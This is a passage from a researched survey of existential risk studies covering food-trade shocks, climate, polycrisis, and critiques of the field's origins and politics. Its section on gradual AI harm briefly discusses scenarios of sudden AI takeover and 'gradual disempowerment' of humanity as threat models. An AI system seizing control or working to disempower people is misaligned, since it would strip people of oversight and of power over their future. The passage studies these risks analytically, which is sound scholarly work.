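Researchers can investigate whether real disasters share a pathway. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (2025), Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues used a model of the international trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which supply about 60% of the calories people eat. They compared two disasters that would reduce harvests by a similar amount worldwide. In one, a nuclear war puts 37 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere and dims the sun. In the other, a severe solar storm or a pandemic disables infrastructure around the world, leaving farmers without much of the industry they depend on.

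Most countries lost between half and all of their imports of these crops in the nuclear scenario, and between a quarter and a half in the infrastructure scenario. The war did more damage because it hit the main exporting countries especially hard, whereas the infrastructure failure spread the losses more evenly.

The two disasters therefore share a pathway, but they would affect individual countries differently. A country that relies on imports would need larger reserves for a nuclear winter than for a failure of the power supply, even if the world lost the same amount of grain in both cases. Writing "food failure: 40%" beside both hazards, as in the invented example, would hide this difference.

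The study covers only the effect of lost harvests on trade, and does not estimate how likely either disaster is. If exporting countries also banned sales abroad, as several did when food prices rose in 2008, importers would lose even more. Jehn works for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes preparation for such events, so an independent group should repeat the work. Still, the study is a good example of what the approach can achieve when researchers choose one system and measure how it fails.

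### Boring apocalypses and unsexy risks

All the scenarios above begin with a dramatic event. The legal scholars Liu, Lauta and Maas argue in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024, first published in 2018) that a catastrophe might not need one. They accept Bostrom's account of the outcome humanity should avoid, but think researchers have examined too few of the ways it could happen. In a "boring apocalypse", civilisation declines through many small failures that worsen one another, none of which looks like the end of the world on its own.

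Liu and colleagues' central formula treats existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. A very large hazard can produce an existential risk by itself, and a minor one can do so if it strikes a sufficiently fragile society. They exempt a few extreme cases, such as a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable, which stronger institutions would not help against.

They sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Some are part of being human, such as the need for a constant supply of food and water. Others exist because people failed to act, as when nobody builds a defence against asteroids. A third group results from negligence, such as building electricity grids so centralised that a solar storm could cut off power to a whole country. Finally, some are deliberate. Nuclear powers that keep missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack accept a greater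 danger of accidental war because they believe this readiness deters their enemies. Laws cannot remove the human need for food, but they can change how a country builds its grid or when it launches its missiles.

The scheme is better as a checklist than as a theory. Its categories overlap, with AI and nuclear weapons each listed as both a deliberate vulnerability and an indirect exposure. The multiplication signs in the formula also can't be taken literally, since nobody has units for measuring a civilisation's vulnerability or exposure.

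Liu and colleagues also argue that if scientists offer a simple technical fix, such as faster vaccine production, politicians may adopt it and consider the problem solved, even though public distrust would stop many people from taking the vaccine. They concede that their own remedies might also backfire, because attempts to make society safer can create new dangers.

Kuhlemann distinguishes "sexy" risks, which strike suddenly, from "unsexy" ones, which grow over decades. This distinction offers one explanation of why researchers neglected slow problems. People judge each year by the year before, so gradual damage never seems unusual. A farm that loses 1% of its topsoil every year will lose about half of it in 70 years, even though no single year looks like a disaster.

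Kuhlemann's main example is overpopulation, which she considers the most neglected global catastrophic risk. This example has become much less convincing, because birth rates have fallen in most of the world and the United Nations projected in 2024 that the population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The distinction is still helpful, but it describes how much attention a risk gets, not how dangerous it is. Researchers may ignore a slow problem because it is dull, or because they have good reason to think that people will cope with it.

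### Extreme climate change

Climate change is the most important test of this approach, because heat alone is unlikely to kill everyone. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued that scientists had studied the worst cases too little, and that the greatest dangers might come from warming's indirect effects. Warming could contribute to a war or an epidemic, strain several systems until they fail together, or leave humanity too weak to recover from another disaster.

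One of their analyses combined a projection of extreme heat with data on where people live and which states are fragile. At the time, about 30 million people lived in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. By 2070, if emissions and population growth were both fairly high, the figure could reach two billion. The affected areas would include seven laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and parts of two countries with nuclear weapons. Analysts who studied climate and security separately would not see where disasters of both kinds could meet, though the overlap is not a forecast of nuclear war.

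Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie objected that climate scientists already paid a lot of attention to extreme scenarios, and that exaggerating the danger could do harm. Kemp and his co-authors answered that catastrophic outcomes remained neglected. Both claims may be true, because many studies assume very high emissions, but far fewer trace how failed harvests could lead to the collapse of a state. The objection is strongest against people who treat the hottest scenario as the most likely. Kemp's group wanted to study that scenario because it would be so bad, not because they expected it.

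Damage to the climate may also come in jumps. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), coral reefs have already passed their tipping point, the level of stress beyond which a change continues on its own, and may cease to function within a decade. Baum and Handoh's distinction applies here too, because losing the reefs would be terrible for people who depend on fishing but would not by itself be a catastrophe for humanity.

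### How the world makes itself fragile

In 2025 Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues drew much of this work together. They observed that human society now produces most of the worst hazards, such as nuclear weapons, advanced AI and greenhouse gases, as well as the weaknesses that make these hazards worse. They think this happens because competition rewards what is good for a company or a country, which is often bad for the world. For example, a firm that keeps no spare stock has lower costs than its rivals, but if its supplier fails, everyone who depends on the firm suffers.

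They add two ideas to hazard and vulnerability. One is amplification, the process by which a shock grows after it strikes. In March 2021, a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal and held up billions of dollars' worth of trade. People's reactions can also amplify a shock. When food becomes expensive, governments restrict exports to protect their own citizens, which usually raises prices further.

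The other idea is latent risk, which lies dormant until conditions change. For example, people have already burned most of the coal and oil that was easy to reach. This makes little difference today, because industry can reach the rest, but survivors of a worldwide collapse might be unable to industrialise again. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that any reasoning about such a world is speculative.

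They argue that the world has become more vulnerable to the largest shocks because its parts are more closely connected, it relies on fewer kinds of crops and suppliers, and most people could not survive without advanced technology. They use a borrowed thought experiment to explain the problem with connections. If you tie together a hundred ladders leaning against a wall, each is much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all will.

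Sceptics can point out that famines kill far fewer people than they did a century ago, partly because trade brings food to places where the harvest has failed. Arnscheidt and colleagues accept that connections protect against small shocks. If they are right about the ladders, we can learn little about a very large shock from a long run of good years. But those good years are not evidence that the danger has grown either, and Arnscheidt and colleagues offer more examples of fragility than measurements of it.

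Arnscheidt and colleagues admit that talk of a "global system" can also hide who is responsible. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and 78 fossil fuel producers account for more than 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. An analyst who blames the system for these dangers may overlook how much a few governments and companies could do about them.

Other researchers use the word "polycrisis" for several crises that become entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. Michael Lawrence and colleagues at the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, distinguish slow stresses, sudden triggers and the crises that follow. Sri Lanka in 2022 is a small-scale example. Debt, the loss of tourists during the pandemic and a ban on chemical fertiliser had already weakened the economy when Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up the price of fuel. The government defaulted on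 its debts, and in July the president fled the country.

Sri Lanka could turn to foreign lenders, as countries in trouble usually can, but in a worldwide polycrisis there would be nobody outside the crisis to ask for help. In *Global Systemic Stresses*, Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025) concentrate on the slow stresses, which they regard as the drivers of polycrisis. This focus makes sense because people can often reduce a debt or refill a grain store but can rarely predict the trigger.

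### Gradual harm from AI

The same reasoning has changed how some researchers think about AI. The founders mostly worried about a superintelligent machine that takes control fairly quickly. Liu and colleagues replied in 2018 that much weaker systems could also be dangerous in combination with other things. AI surveillance might help the police catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also keep a dictator in power. And if AI could find hidden nuclear missiles, a government that feared losing its missiles might be tempted to fire them first.

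*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) develops this point using Toby Ord's idea of a "risk factor", which makes some other catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with, even if it would not destroy humanity itself. Ord's usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead them to build and use more dangerous weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think AI is already a risk factor when it intensifies rivalry between countries, gives companies power over governments and spreads false information. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, without measurements. It also deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits, so it cannot show whether AI increases the total risk.

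In 2025 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh stated the position most clearly by distinguishing "decisive" from "accumulative" existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is the sudden AI takeover that the field's founders feared. In an accumulative one, AI gradually damages public trust, security and the economy until a shock that society would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

The same year, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described another gradual route, "gradual disempowerment". Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI can fill most of these roles, leaders will have less reason to care what people want, and voters may have little influence left. Even without an AI rebellion, people could lose control of their future for good while staying alive and even comfortable, which would count as an existential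 catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

These accounts do not require a machine to defeat everyone who tries to stop it, which is one of the most disputed steps in the argument about AI. But they add a new difficulty, because a gradual process gives people time to notice and respond. Societies have recovered some control over powerful new industries before, for example by regulating railways, banks and drug companies. The best reply is that AI could weaken the means of recovery. Voters who no longer trust any source of information will find it hard to agree on a law, and workers whose labour is no longer needed will have little leverage if they strike. Nobody yet knows whether the damage or the correction will move faster, and the answer may well differ between countries.

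### Can anyone measure it or prove it wrong?

Critics of the systems approach object that it can explain any outcome, because an analyst can always find weaknesses that contributed to a civilisation's collapse or credit its survival to resilience. The historical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Avin and colleagues cite Easter Island, where people supposedly cut down the palms, ruined their food supply and caused their society to collapse. In 2024 geneticists who studied the remains of 15 islanders found no sign that the population had crashed before Europeans arrived.

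Defenders can reply that the founders' estimates, such as Ord's one in ten for AI, are no easier to test. Parts of a systems account can be checked against smaller events. A model of the food trade should reproduce what happened to imports in 2008 or 2022, and if it doesn't, researchers have a reason to change it.

This reply works for models of particular systems, such as food, electricity or shipping, but not yet for claims about civilisation as a whole. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not a complete causal model, and that nobody knows all the possible outcomes, let alone how likely each one is. Most of the frameworks help researchers decide what to look for, but do not predict what will happen.

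### If everything counts, where should a small field begin?

Another objection is that almost any social problem makes society more vulnerable. Liu and colleagues' list of vulnerabilities includes flaws in computer chips, physical greetings that spread disease, high birth rates and a shortage of words for talking about existential risk. A few hundred researchers cannot work on all of these, and most of the problems already have specialists. The founders' case for a narrow field seems strong here.

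Supporters answer that a broad search can still produce a short list of priorities. *What could go wrong?* explains that a 2023 report for the UN's disaster office focused on hazards with "escalation potential", meaning those that could set off a chain of failures leading to a global catastrophe. Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend looking for "leverage points", where a modest effort would have a large effect, such as controlling access to the computing power needed to train advanced AI.

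Research on food security shows that this kind of selection is possible. Jehn and colleagues trace a distinct body of research on global resilience and food back to 2015 and report that the field's founding works directly inspired it. A small group of researchers took up the founders' concern with the worst cases, with a narrower focus than most work on nuclear war. They picked one system that several disasters would damage and worked on how to feed people afterwards.

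But choosing a system in this way requires at least rough estimates. In the worked example, the case for food relief depended entirely on whether the war and the eruption caused the same kind of failure. Researchers who refuse to make such estimates because they consider the world too complex will have no good way to justify studying topsoil instead of banking.

### How much of this could end in extinction?

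The main objection from the founders' supporters is that few of the added problems could plausibly kill everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that extinction is most likely where prevention, response and resilience are all weak. Soil erosion does not fit that description well, because people would have decades to respond and some regions would keep enough soil to support a smaller population. Even a nuclear winter might leave over two billion people alive, since Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion.

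The 2.2% in the worked example is the chance of a worldwide famine without relief. If one in a hundred such famines ended in extinction, the chance of extinction would be 0.022%, or about one in 4,500. Someone who cares only about extinction and accepts anything close to Ord's estimate for AI should probably work on AI.

Supporters of the systems approach reply, first, that a disaster could end humanity without killing everyone at once. Small, isolated groups of survivors might dwindle until they could no longer cooperate well enough to feed and protect themselves, and a second disaster could kill those who remained. This is possible, but Arnscheidt and colleagues concede that extinction remains "a high bar", and people lived in small groups without industry for most of their history.

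The second reply is stronger, because a problem that could never cause extinction directly may still add to the risk of it. Weak institutions and hungry populations could make a nuclear war more likely, and a world in crisis may be worse at controlling dangerous technology. How much each problem adds to the risk is an empirical question that nobody has tried to answer for most of the problems on these lists.

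The objection also does not apply to people trying to prevent global catastrophes of any kind. For them, a famine that kills a billion people is one of the worst things that could happen, whether or not the survivors rebuild.

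## Criticism from the humanities, international relations and technology ethics

When existential risk researchers say humanity would recover from a disaster, they mean the species would. Particular peoples, languages and ways of life could still disappear for good. Literary scholars and Indigenous philosophers base much of their criticism of the field on this difference. Specialists in international relations worry more about what governments might do in humanity's name, and two prominent critics of the AI industry trace the field's ideas to eugenics. These critics disagree on many points, but most connect the field's faults to the people and traditions it came from.

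### Genocide and the missing scholarship

In 2021 the literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods published *Calamity Theory*, a short book of three critiques of existential risk. Its opening chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, attacks Bostrom's 2002 definition, which requires a risk to be both global and terminal. Bostrom's example of a terminal but local risk was genocide, and he added that several American Indian nations had suffered it. Schuster and Woods think this way of sorting disasters is callous and mistaken.

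They argue that people who commit genocide want to change what humanity is by removing some ways of being human forever. They draw on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who described concentration camps as laboratories for changing human nature. On this view, genocide permanently reduces humanity's potential, which is close to Bostrom's wording.

Bostrom's definition also requires the loss to be drastic for humanity as a whole, so he can consistently say that no past genocide meets it. In 2013 he published a graph of world population since 1900 and remarked that the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust "scarcely register". But the line keeps rising because other people have children, so a test based only on whether total population recovers will miss the permanent loss of a murdered community.

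Schuster and Woods also dispute Bostrom's claim that academics neglect the subject. He had searched the SCOPUS database and found about 900 papers on dung beetles but fewer than 50 on human extinction. They repeated his search in March 2020, added other terms and tried JSTOR, which mostly covers the humanities and social sciences.

| Search term | Results in SCOPUS | Results in JSTOR |
|---|---|---|
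| Dung beetles | 2,103 | not reported |
| Human extinction | 100 | 66,809 |
| Genocide | 7,166 | 43,926 |
| Extinction | 138,280 | 134,089 |
| Existential risk | just over 100 | just over 100 |

The SCOPUS results support Bostrom's original point, since results for dung beetles still outnumbered those for human extinction by 21 to one. The JSTOR figure for human extinction is hard to believe, because it is higher than the figure for genocide. It is also almost exactly half the figure for "extinction", so the search probably picked up every text that contained both words anywhere, including articles on how human hunters affected mammoths. Schuster and Woods themselves warn that psychologists use "extinction" to mean something unrelated.

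The count for genocide shows that a large body of research exists, but not that existential risk researchers ignore it. Showing that would require counting how often existential risk papers cite genocide scholars, which Schuster and Woods did not do.

If they are right about the neglect, it could matter even to someone who cares only about extinction. Several of the field's scenarios depend on a person or group willing to kill everybody. Genocide scholars study how leaders decide on mass killing, why ordinary people take part and what has stopped them. Their work is some of the best evidence available on how such willingness arises. Émile Torres, one of the people inside the field who had written about it, listed dictators, believers in a violent apocalypse and "ecoterrorists" among the dangerous agents. Schuster and Woods ask how anyone would tell a real plotter from an author of bleak fiction,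 and warn that the search for plotters could lead to mass surveillance.

Hecker (2018) had already pointed out a similar gap in a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*. Hecker observed that history and political theory played little part in the field, and that its members therefore thought they were almost alone in their concerns. Arendt, Martin Heidegger and Günther Anders had written about modern technology and human survival in the decades after 1945. Hecker found that political scientists had in turn barely mentioned existential risk theory, apart from two references by scholars of international relations.

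Schuster and Woods's strongest criticism is of maxipok, Bostrom's rule of aiming for an "okay outcome". A long, peaceful future in which people remain human does not count as okay under his definitions, so the rule demands far more than its name suggests. Some recent work avoids this problem by using a narrower definition. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review from Cambridge, sets aside the "more esoteric dystopian scenarios" and covers only existential risks that relate to extinction. This removes the duty to become posthuman but still excludes genocide.

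The critics' proposals are less developed than their criticisms. In *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, an essay for the Heidelberg research centre CAPAS, Schuster recommends methods based on consultation, consent and sharing, along with renewable energy, bicycles and fresh water for all. These might well make societies less violent, but he does not explain how they would stop an engineered virus.

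### Security in humanity's name

Tom Hobson, who worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Olaf Corry of the University of Leeds ask what happens when politicians treat extinction as a security problem. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, use securitisation theory, which Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and others in the "Copenhagen School" developed in the 1990s. According to this theory, an issue becomes a matter of security through a sequence of political acts:

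1. Someone with authority declares that a valued thing, usually a state, is in mortal danger.
2. An audience accepts the claim.
3. The audience then tolerates measures it would reject in normal times, such as secrecy, emergency powers or force.

The political scientist Nathan Sears proposed in 2020 that people should use this sequence deliberately, with humanity in place of the state, to win more attention for existential risks. Hobson and Corry credit him with making the field's assumptions about security explicit, but they doubt that people can apply the sequence to humanity without also carrying over the habits of states.

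Their test case is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (good) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons happen to need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could have made them from glass, metal and a battery. A ban would not be enough, because one person in a million might break it. Bostrom therefore thinks such a world would need the constant surveillance that Cremer and Kemp criticised, along with global governance strong enough to stop states.

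This argument rests on the value of civilisation, or humanity. Hobson and Corry point out that people have long fought over who belongs to it, and that colonisers called some peoples "savages" and classed them with nature. Speaking of humanity as a single endangered group can also hide that some people produce most of the danger while others are more exposed to it.

Hobson and Corry distinguish a threat from a risk. A threat is direct and looming, like an army at the border, and a government can stand down when the army leaves. A risk is a condition that could allow harm later. If the danger is that an unknown person may one day build an unknown weapon, surveillance has no obvious end date. They therefore see Bostrom's paper as a path to "pervasive planetary surveillance and pre-emptive global micro-policing".

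No world government exists to run such a system, so existing powers would have to do it. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would act within the present hierarchy of states and present its own interests as humanity's. They borrow the jurist Carl Schmitt's idea that the real sovereign is whoever decides when normal rules no longer apply.

Hobson and Corry, like Cremer and Kemp, whom they cite, write as if Bostrom simply advocated these measures, although his argument is conditional. Their worry still applies, because nobody can check in advance whether the urn contains a black ball. A government that accepted Bostrom's reasoning would have to act on suspicion and could always claim that the next invention might be the fatal one.

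Hobson and Corry have less evidence that the later steps are taking place. They mention that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met leaders of AI companies in 2023 to discuss existential risks. The meeting suggests an audience willing to listen, but it was not an exceptional measure. People have also invoked humanity to restrain governments. In their 1955 manifesto, Russell and Einstein spoke for the whole species against the states that had hydrogen bombs, and this did not lead to a world police force. Whether invoking humanity is dangerous depends largely on the remedy proposed, including who would enforce it, who could overrule them and when their powers would expire.

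Hobson and Corry do not say what a government should do if a black ball did turn up, and Bostrom's defenders can fairly criticize them for this. A society that had refused to discuss the question beforehand would probably leave the decision to its security services.

### Whose world ends?

Audra Mitchell, one of the two scholars whose references Hecker had found, published a much sharper criticism with Aadita Chaudhury in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’* (2020). They examine popular writing by scientists, political scientists and journalists about human extinction, global catastrophic risks and ecological apocalypse. They ask whose world these writers expect to end, and argue that the writers' assumptions reveal a concern with "securing white futures" rather than with the future in general. They contrast these futures with those that Black and Indigenous writers and other people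 of colour have imagined.

The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte supplies much of the historical case. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), he draws on Candis Callison's work to argue that Indigenous peoples have already endured what many others dread about climate change, including ecosystem collapse, economic ruin and forced relocation. In the nineteenth century the United States removed Potawatomi people from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma, where the climate and most of the plants and animals were unfamiliar. The botanist Robin Kimmerer therefore describes today's warming as the second time her people have been forced to adapt to a new climate. Whyte also quotes the scholar Larry Gross, who writes that American Indians "survived the apocalypse".

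The field's own definitions give this argument some support. Heather Davis and Zoe Todd, whom Whyte cites, put the loss of Indigenous life in the Americas after the Europeans arrived at 50 million people. That was about a tenth of the roughly half a billion people then alive, and a tenth is the threshold for a global catastrophe that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues used in 2016. Estimates of the death toll vary widely, and the deaths were spread over a century or more. Still, this is one of very few cases in recorded history that come near the threshold, and anyone who studies how societies collapse and recover should want to know how the survivors kept their communities going.

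Whyte also writes about the ethics of the future. The Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan* means both ancestor and descendant, and he describes a way of reasoning in which people imagine how their ancestors and descendants would judge what they are doing now. They ask, among other things, how to become a good ancestor. People who reason this way care about the long term without adding up lives. They have duties to particular descendants and to the places where those descendants will live, and may have no view on whether a galaxy full of people would be better than a planet full of them.

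Indigenous writers do not all want the same future. Political Theology Network's *The End of This World Portends the Birth of a New One* discusses a text by "Indigenous anti-futurists" who welcome the end of the colonial world and expect Indigenous peoples to outlive it. They use "world" to mean a social order, whereas Bostrom is concerned with the survival and potential of all intelligent life from Earth. People who miss this difference can misunderstand each other, since someone who hopes for the end of colonialism is not hoping for human extinction. Chipato and Chandler (2023), in *After the end of the world?*, note that such alternative futures have become central to critical and decolonial work in international relations.

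Mitchell and Chaudhury's claim about motives is harder to accept. Authors may overlook colonial history because they never learned it, not because they want to protect a white future in particular. Preventing an asteroid impact large enough to kill everyone would benefit Indigenous people as much as anyone else.

Whose future it is matters much more in disasters that some people survive. In Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars, it makes no difference who the surviving 1% are, but in practice it would matter a great deal. If a rich country built refuges and stored food for its own citizens, it could reduce the risk of extinction while leaving most of the world's peoples to die out. Someone who measured only the chance of extinction would count that as a success.

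### TESCREAL and eugenics

The most widely discussed of these attacks is "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru and Torres in the journal *First Monday*. Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in a dispute over a paper on language models. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect a superintelligent machine to transform history, cosmists hope that altered humans and machines will spread through space, and Rationalists are the community that formed around the forum LessWrong. Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents the paper on its *The TESCREAL Bundle* page as an explanation of why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do almost any intellectual task.

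Gebru and Torres offer several kinds of evidence, including intellectual ancestry. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society. An essay from the University of Fribourg argues that the extropian Max More largely repeated Huxley's ideas when he called on people to take charge of their own evolution.

Gebru and Torres also point to a continuity of ideas with eugenics. They distinguish two waves of it, as Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper. First-wave eugenicists tried to control who had children, often by forced sterilisation, while second-wave eugenicists look to genetic engineering and usually leave the choice to parents. Gebru and Torres think both waves rank people by intelligence. One of their examples is the entry for "dysgenic pressures" in Bostrom's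 2002 list of disasters, the worry that intellectually gifted people have too few children. But Bostrom also wrote that measured IQ was rising and that evolution was too slow for the problem to matter.

More damaging evidence came from the transhumanist mailing lists. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1990s email in which he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. He repudiated the email and said he did not support eugenics in the usual sense of the term. Critics objected that he left it to others to say whether genes explain any differences between groups. The email is strong evidence of what one founder was willing to write in that circle, but weaker evidence about researchers who joined the field twenty years later.

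The last part of the case is that many of the same people belonged to several of the seven movements, and that donors from these circles supported early AI companies. This part is largely correct for the years when the field began.

Ozy Brennan replied to Gebru and Torres in the magazine *Asterisk* with *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which calls TESCREAL "a loosely connected group of beliefs" and asks whether the label is informative. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes some researchers who object that the term conflates distinct ideas and who say that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. The organisation Globaia, in its summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, also warns that people associated with these movements do not all hold every view in the bundle, and that many who work on AI do not know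 how close they are to it.

The label is a poor predictor of what people want done about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to halt development, while other people in the bundle want to speed it up. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, concludes that longtermism can support either position. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, an essay for Truthdig, Torres describes the disagreement as a family quarrel between "boosters" and "doomers" with common origins. That may be good history, but it helps little in predicting which policy someone in the bundle will support.

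Critics who use the label "longtermist" loosely can also misrepresent particular people. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) presents the investor Marc Andreessen's demand for faster AI as a "longtermist obligation". But Andreessen was talking about people who die now from car crashes and disease, and his manifesto lists "existential risk" among the ideas he opposes. Bostrom's longtermist argument of 2003 led to the opposite advice.

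Gebru and Torres make a better argument that does not depend on intellectual ancestry. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, such as reading X-rays, because they know what it should do, but that nobody can write a full set of tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Many people who worry about extinction would agree.

### What a field's origins can and cannot show

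Judging a belief false because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Karl Pearson was a committed eugenicist, but researchers now use statistical methods he developed to measure racial bias in algorithms. Hermann Muller, who signed the 1955 manifesto against nuclear war, wanted to breed better people with sperm from outstanding men. Their support for eugenics doesn't make the statistics wrong or hydrogen bombs safe. Likewise, Huxley's leadership of a eugenics society doesn't affect whether an engineered virus could kill everyone.

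A claim's origins matter more when it rests on someone's judgement. A reader can check Thorstad's arithmetic without knowing anything about him, but can't check Ord's estimate for AI in the same way because it is a personal judgement, and people from similar backgrounds may well lean in the same direction. That is a reason to seek estimates from people with other backgrounds, though not evidence that Ord's figure is too high or too low.

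Critics can also make the more modest claim that a field's origins explain which questions its members never asked. Unlike a charge of hidden motives, this claim can be checked. Silva and Oduro (2026) attempted something close to such a check in *Whose Safety?*, using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They drew on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as if he represented all of humanity. They stated beforehand which results would count against their argument.

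Of the 2,182 papers classed as AI safety, only eight mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the papers on AI ethics.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. Each paper could have only one main class, and Silva and Oduro defined AI ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, and AI safety as research on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper about a racist algorithm would therefore usually count as ethics, however dangerous its authors thought the algorithm was. The models also classified papers from titles and abstracts alone. The finding that 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements depends less on the definitions. Researchers who mostly run tests on AI models will learn little about how those models affect people.

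The study covers AI safety, which overlaps with existential risk studies but is much larger and includes many engineers with no interest in extinction. A missing topic is also not always a fault. Papers on tracking asteroids probably never mention race either, and mentioning it would not help find asteroids sooner. A critic who objects to an omission has to show that the question was relevant, that people with other backgrounds were more likely to ask it, and that the answer could change a conclusion.

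Some of the critics' examples meet this test better than others. How Indigenous communities survived the loss of most of their members is plainly relevant to research on recovery from collapse, and the answer could change estimates of whether survivors would rebuild. Indigenous scholars were asking about this while the field mostly was not. Research on genocide also passes the first part of the test, though nobody has shown how far it would change the field's estimates. The complaint that Bostrom offers no critique of capitalism is harder to assess, because Schuster and Woods do not say which of his conclusions would change if he offered one.

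Some existential risk researchers accept much of this criticism. They agree that a community drawn mainly from elite universities in rich countries will overlook important values, and that its plans for the future will lack legitimacy with everyone else. They want the field to include people from many more societies and to use ethical frameworks other than utilitarianism. But they reject how Torres makes the case. They think the hostility puts off people from other backgrounds who might have joined, and lets members who oppose reform dismiss all criticism as bad faith.

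Bristow and colleagues describe similar damage on both sides of the dispute over AI. People worried about extinction have dismissed discrimination as a "pet issue", and their opponents have called the fear of extinction a fetish. Yet the two groups support many of the same regulations, and both distrust the technology companies. A calm tone would have made it easier for a researcher to concede that the field had neglected the history of genocide without seeming to confess to a racist ideology. It would not have spared the critics every difficulty, since Cremer said that colleagues had pressed her not to publish a paper that accused nobody of eugenics.

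## The pluralism statement and attempts to widen participation

By 2022 some of the field's own researchers had begun to act on this criticism. They drew up questions for their colleagues to debate, held a workshop and published statements of principle. Others started projects in countries where hardly anyone worked on existential risk. Governments and the United Nations were also starting to use the field's terms, which gave people outside the field another way to influence what it studied.

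### Seven questions

In June 2022, six months after Cremer and Kemp's preprint, three researchers with ties to the Cambridge centre described the field as standing "at a crossroads". Sundaram, Maas and Beard (2022), in *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, thought that many risks were becoming more urgent just as people in power were starting to listen. They wanted their colleagues to discuss seven questions:

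1. How can researchers choose which risks to put first?
2. Why put extreme technological risks ahead of other global problems, and what are the possible downsides of the field?
3. What are the different ways of studying and managing these risks?
4. How can the field pursue a coherent scientific approach?
5. How should it try to influence the world?
6. How diverse is it, and how would more diversity help?
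7. How can its members best reflect on these questions, and communicate about them, as the field grows?

The founders already had answers to several of these questions. Bostrom would settle the first two by asking how much of the future's value each problem puts at stake. Sundaram and her co-authors treated such answers as open to debate, which makes their list an agenda for reform. The second question goes furthest, because to answer it researchers must consider whether their own work could do harm.

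Sundaram, Maas and Beard (2024) later built a book chapter, *From Evaluation to Action*, around seven questions about managing extreme technological risk. They did not offer definitive answers, but tried to explain why people might answer them differently. The questions don't commit anyone to a position, so a researcher who thinks Bostrom was right can answer all seven and carry on as before.

### The workshop and the statement

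From 11 to 14 May 2023, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk held a joint workshop on "pluralisms" in the field. Pluralism here is the view that a field should include several methods, value systems and kinds of participant, in open disagreement. Eighteen attendees signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which was written mainly by Gideon Futerman of Oxford and published on 15 August. Futerman (2023) posted a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum the next day. Another signatory, Mónica Ulloa Ruiz, translated the statement into Spanish.

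The signatories came from several sides of the dispute. Anders Sandberg had been part of the transhumanist circle from which the field grew, and David Thorstad had disputed the field's calculations. Beard and Maas, two of the three people who had posed the seven questions, also signed, as did Florian Jehn, who works on food security, and Thomas Meier, who directed a centre for apocalyptic studies in Heidelberg.

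The signatories were less varied geographically. Nine of the 18 gave an affiliation in Oxford, Cambridge or London, and only Ulloa Ruiz named an organisation that works mainly on Latin America. Nobody named one in Africa or Asia. Futerman admitted that the group was probably more uniform than he would have liked. He had invited only people at the workshop to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't measure how much support the statement had in the wider field.

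The signatories do not agree on what an existential risk is. Some use one of the field's established definitions, while others follow Mitchell and Chaudhury and see no sharp line between these risks and threats to particular communities or "worlds". The signatories think they can work together anyway, and they want four main changes:

- **More disciplines.** The field should draw on political science, peace studies, archaeology, anthropology, sociology and the social study of science.
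- **More kinds of people.** Researchers should work on equal terms with people outside the United States and northern Europe, and with people whom nobody usually counts as experts.
- **Shared power over support.** This power should be "distributed among the community rather than allocated by a few actors and funders".
- **More thought about publishing.** Researchers should discuss what peer review is for and when they need it.

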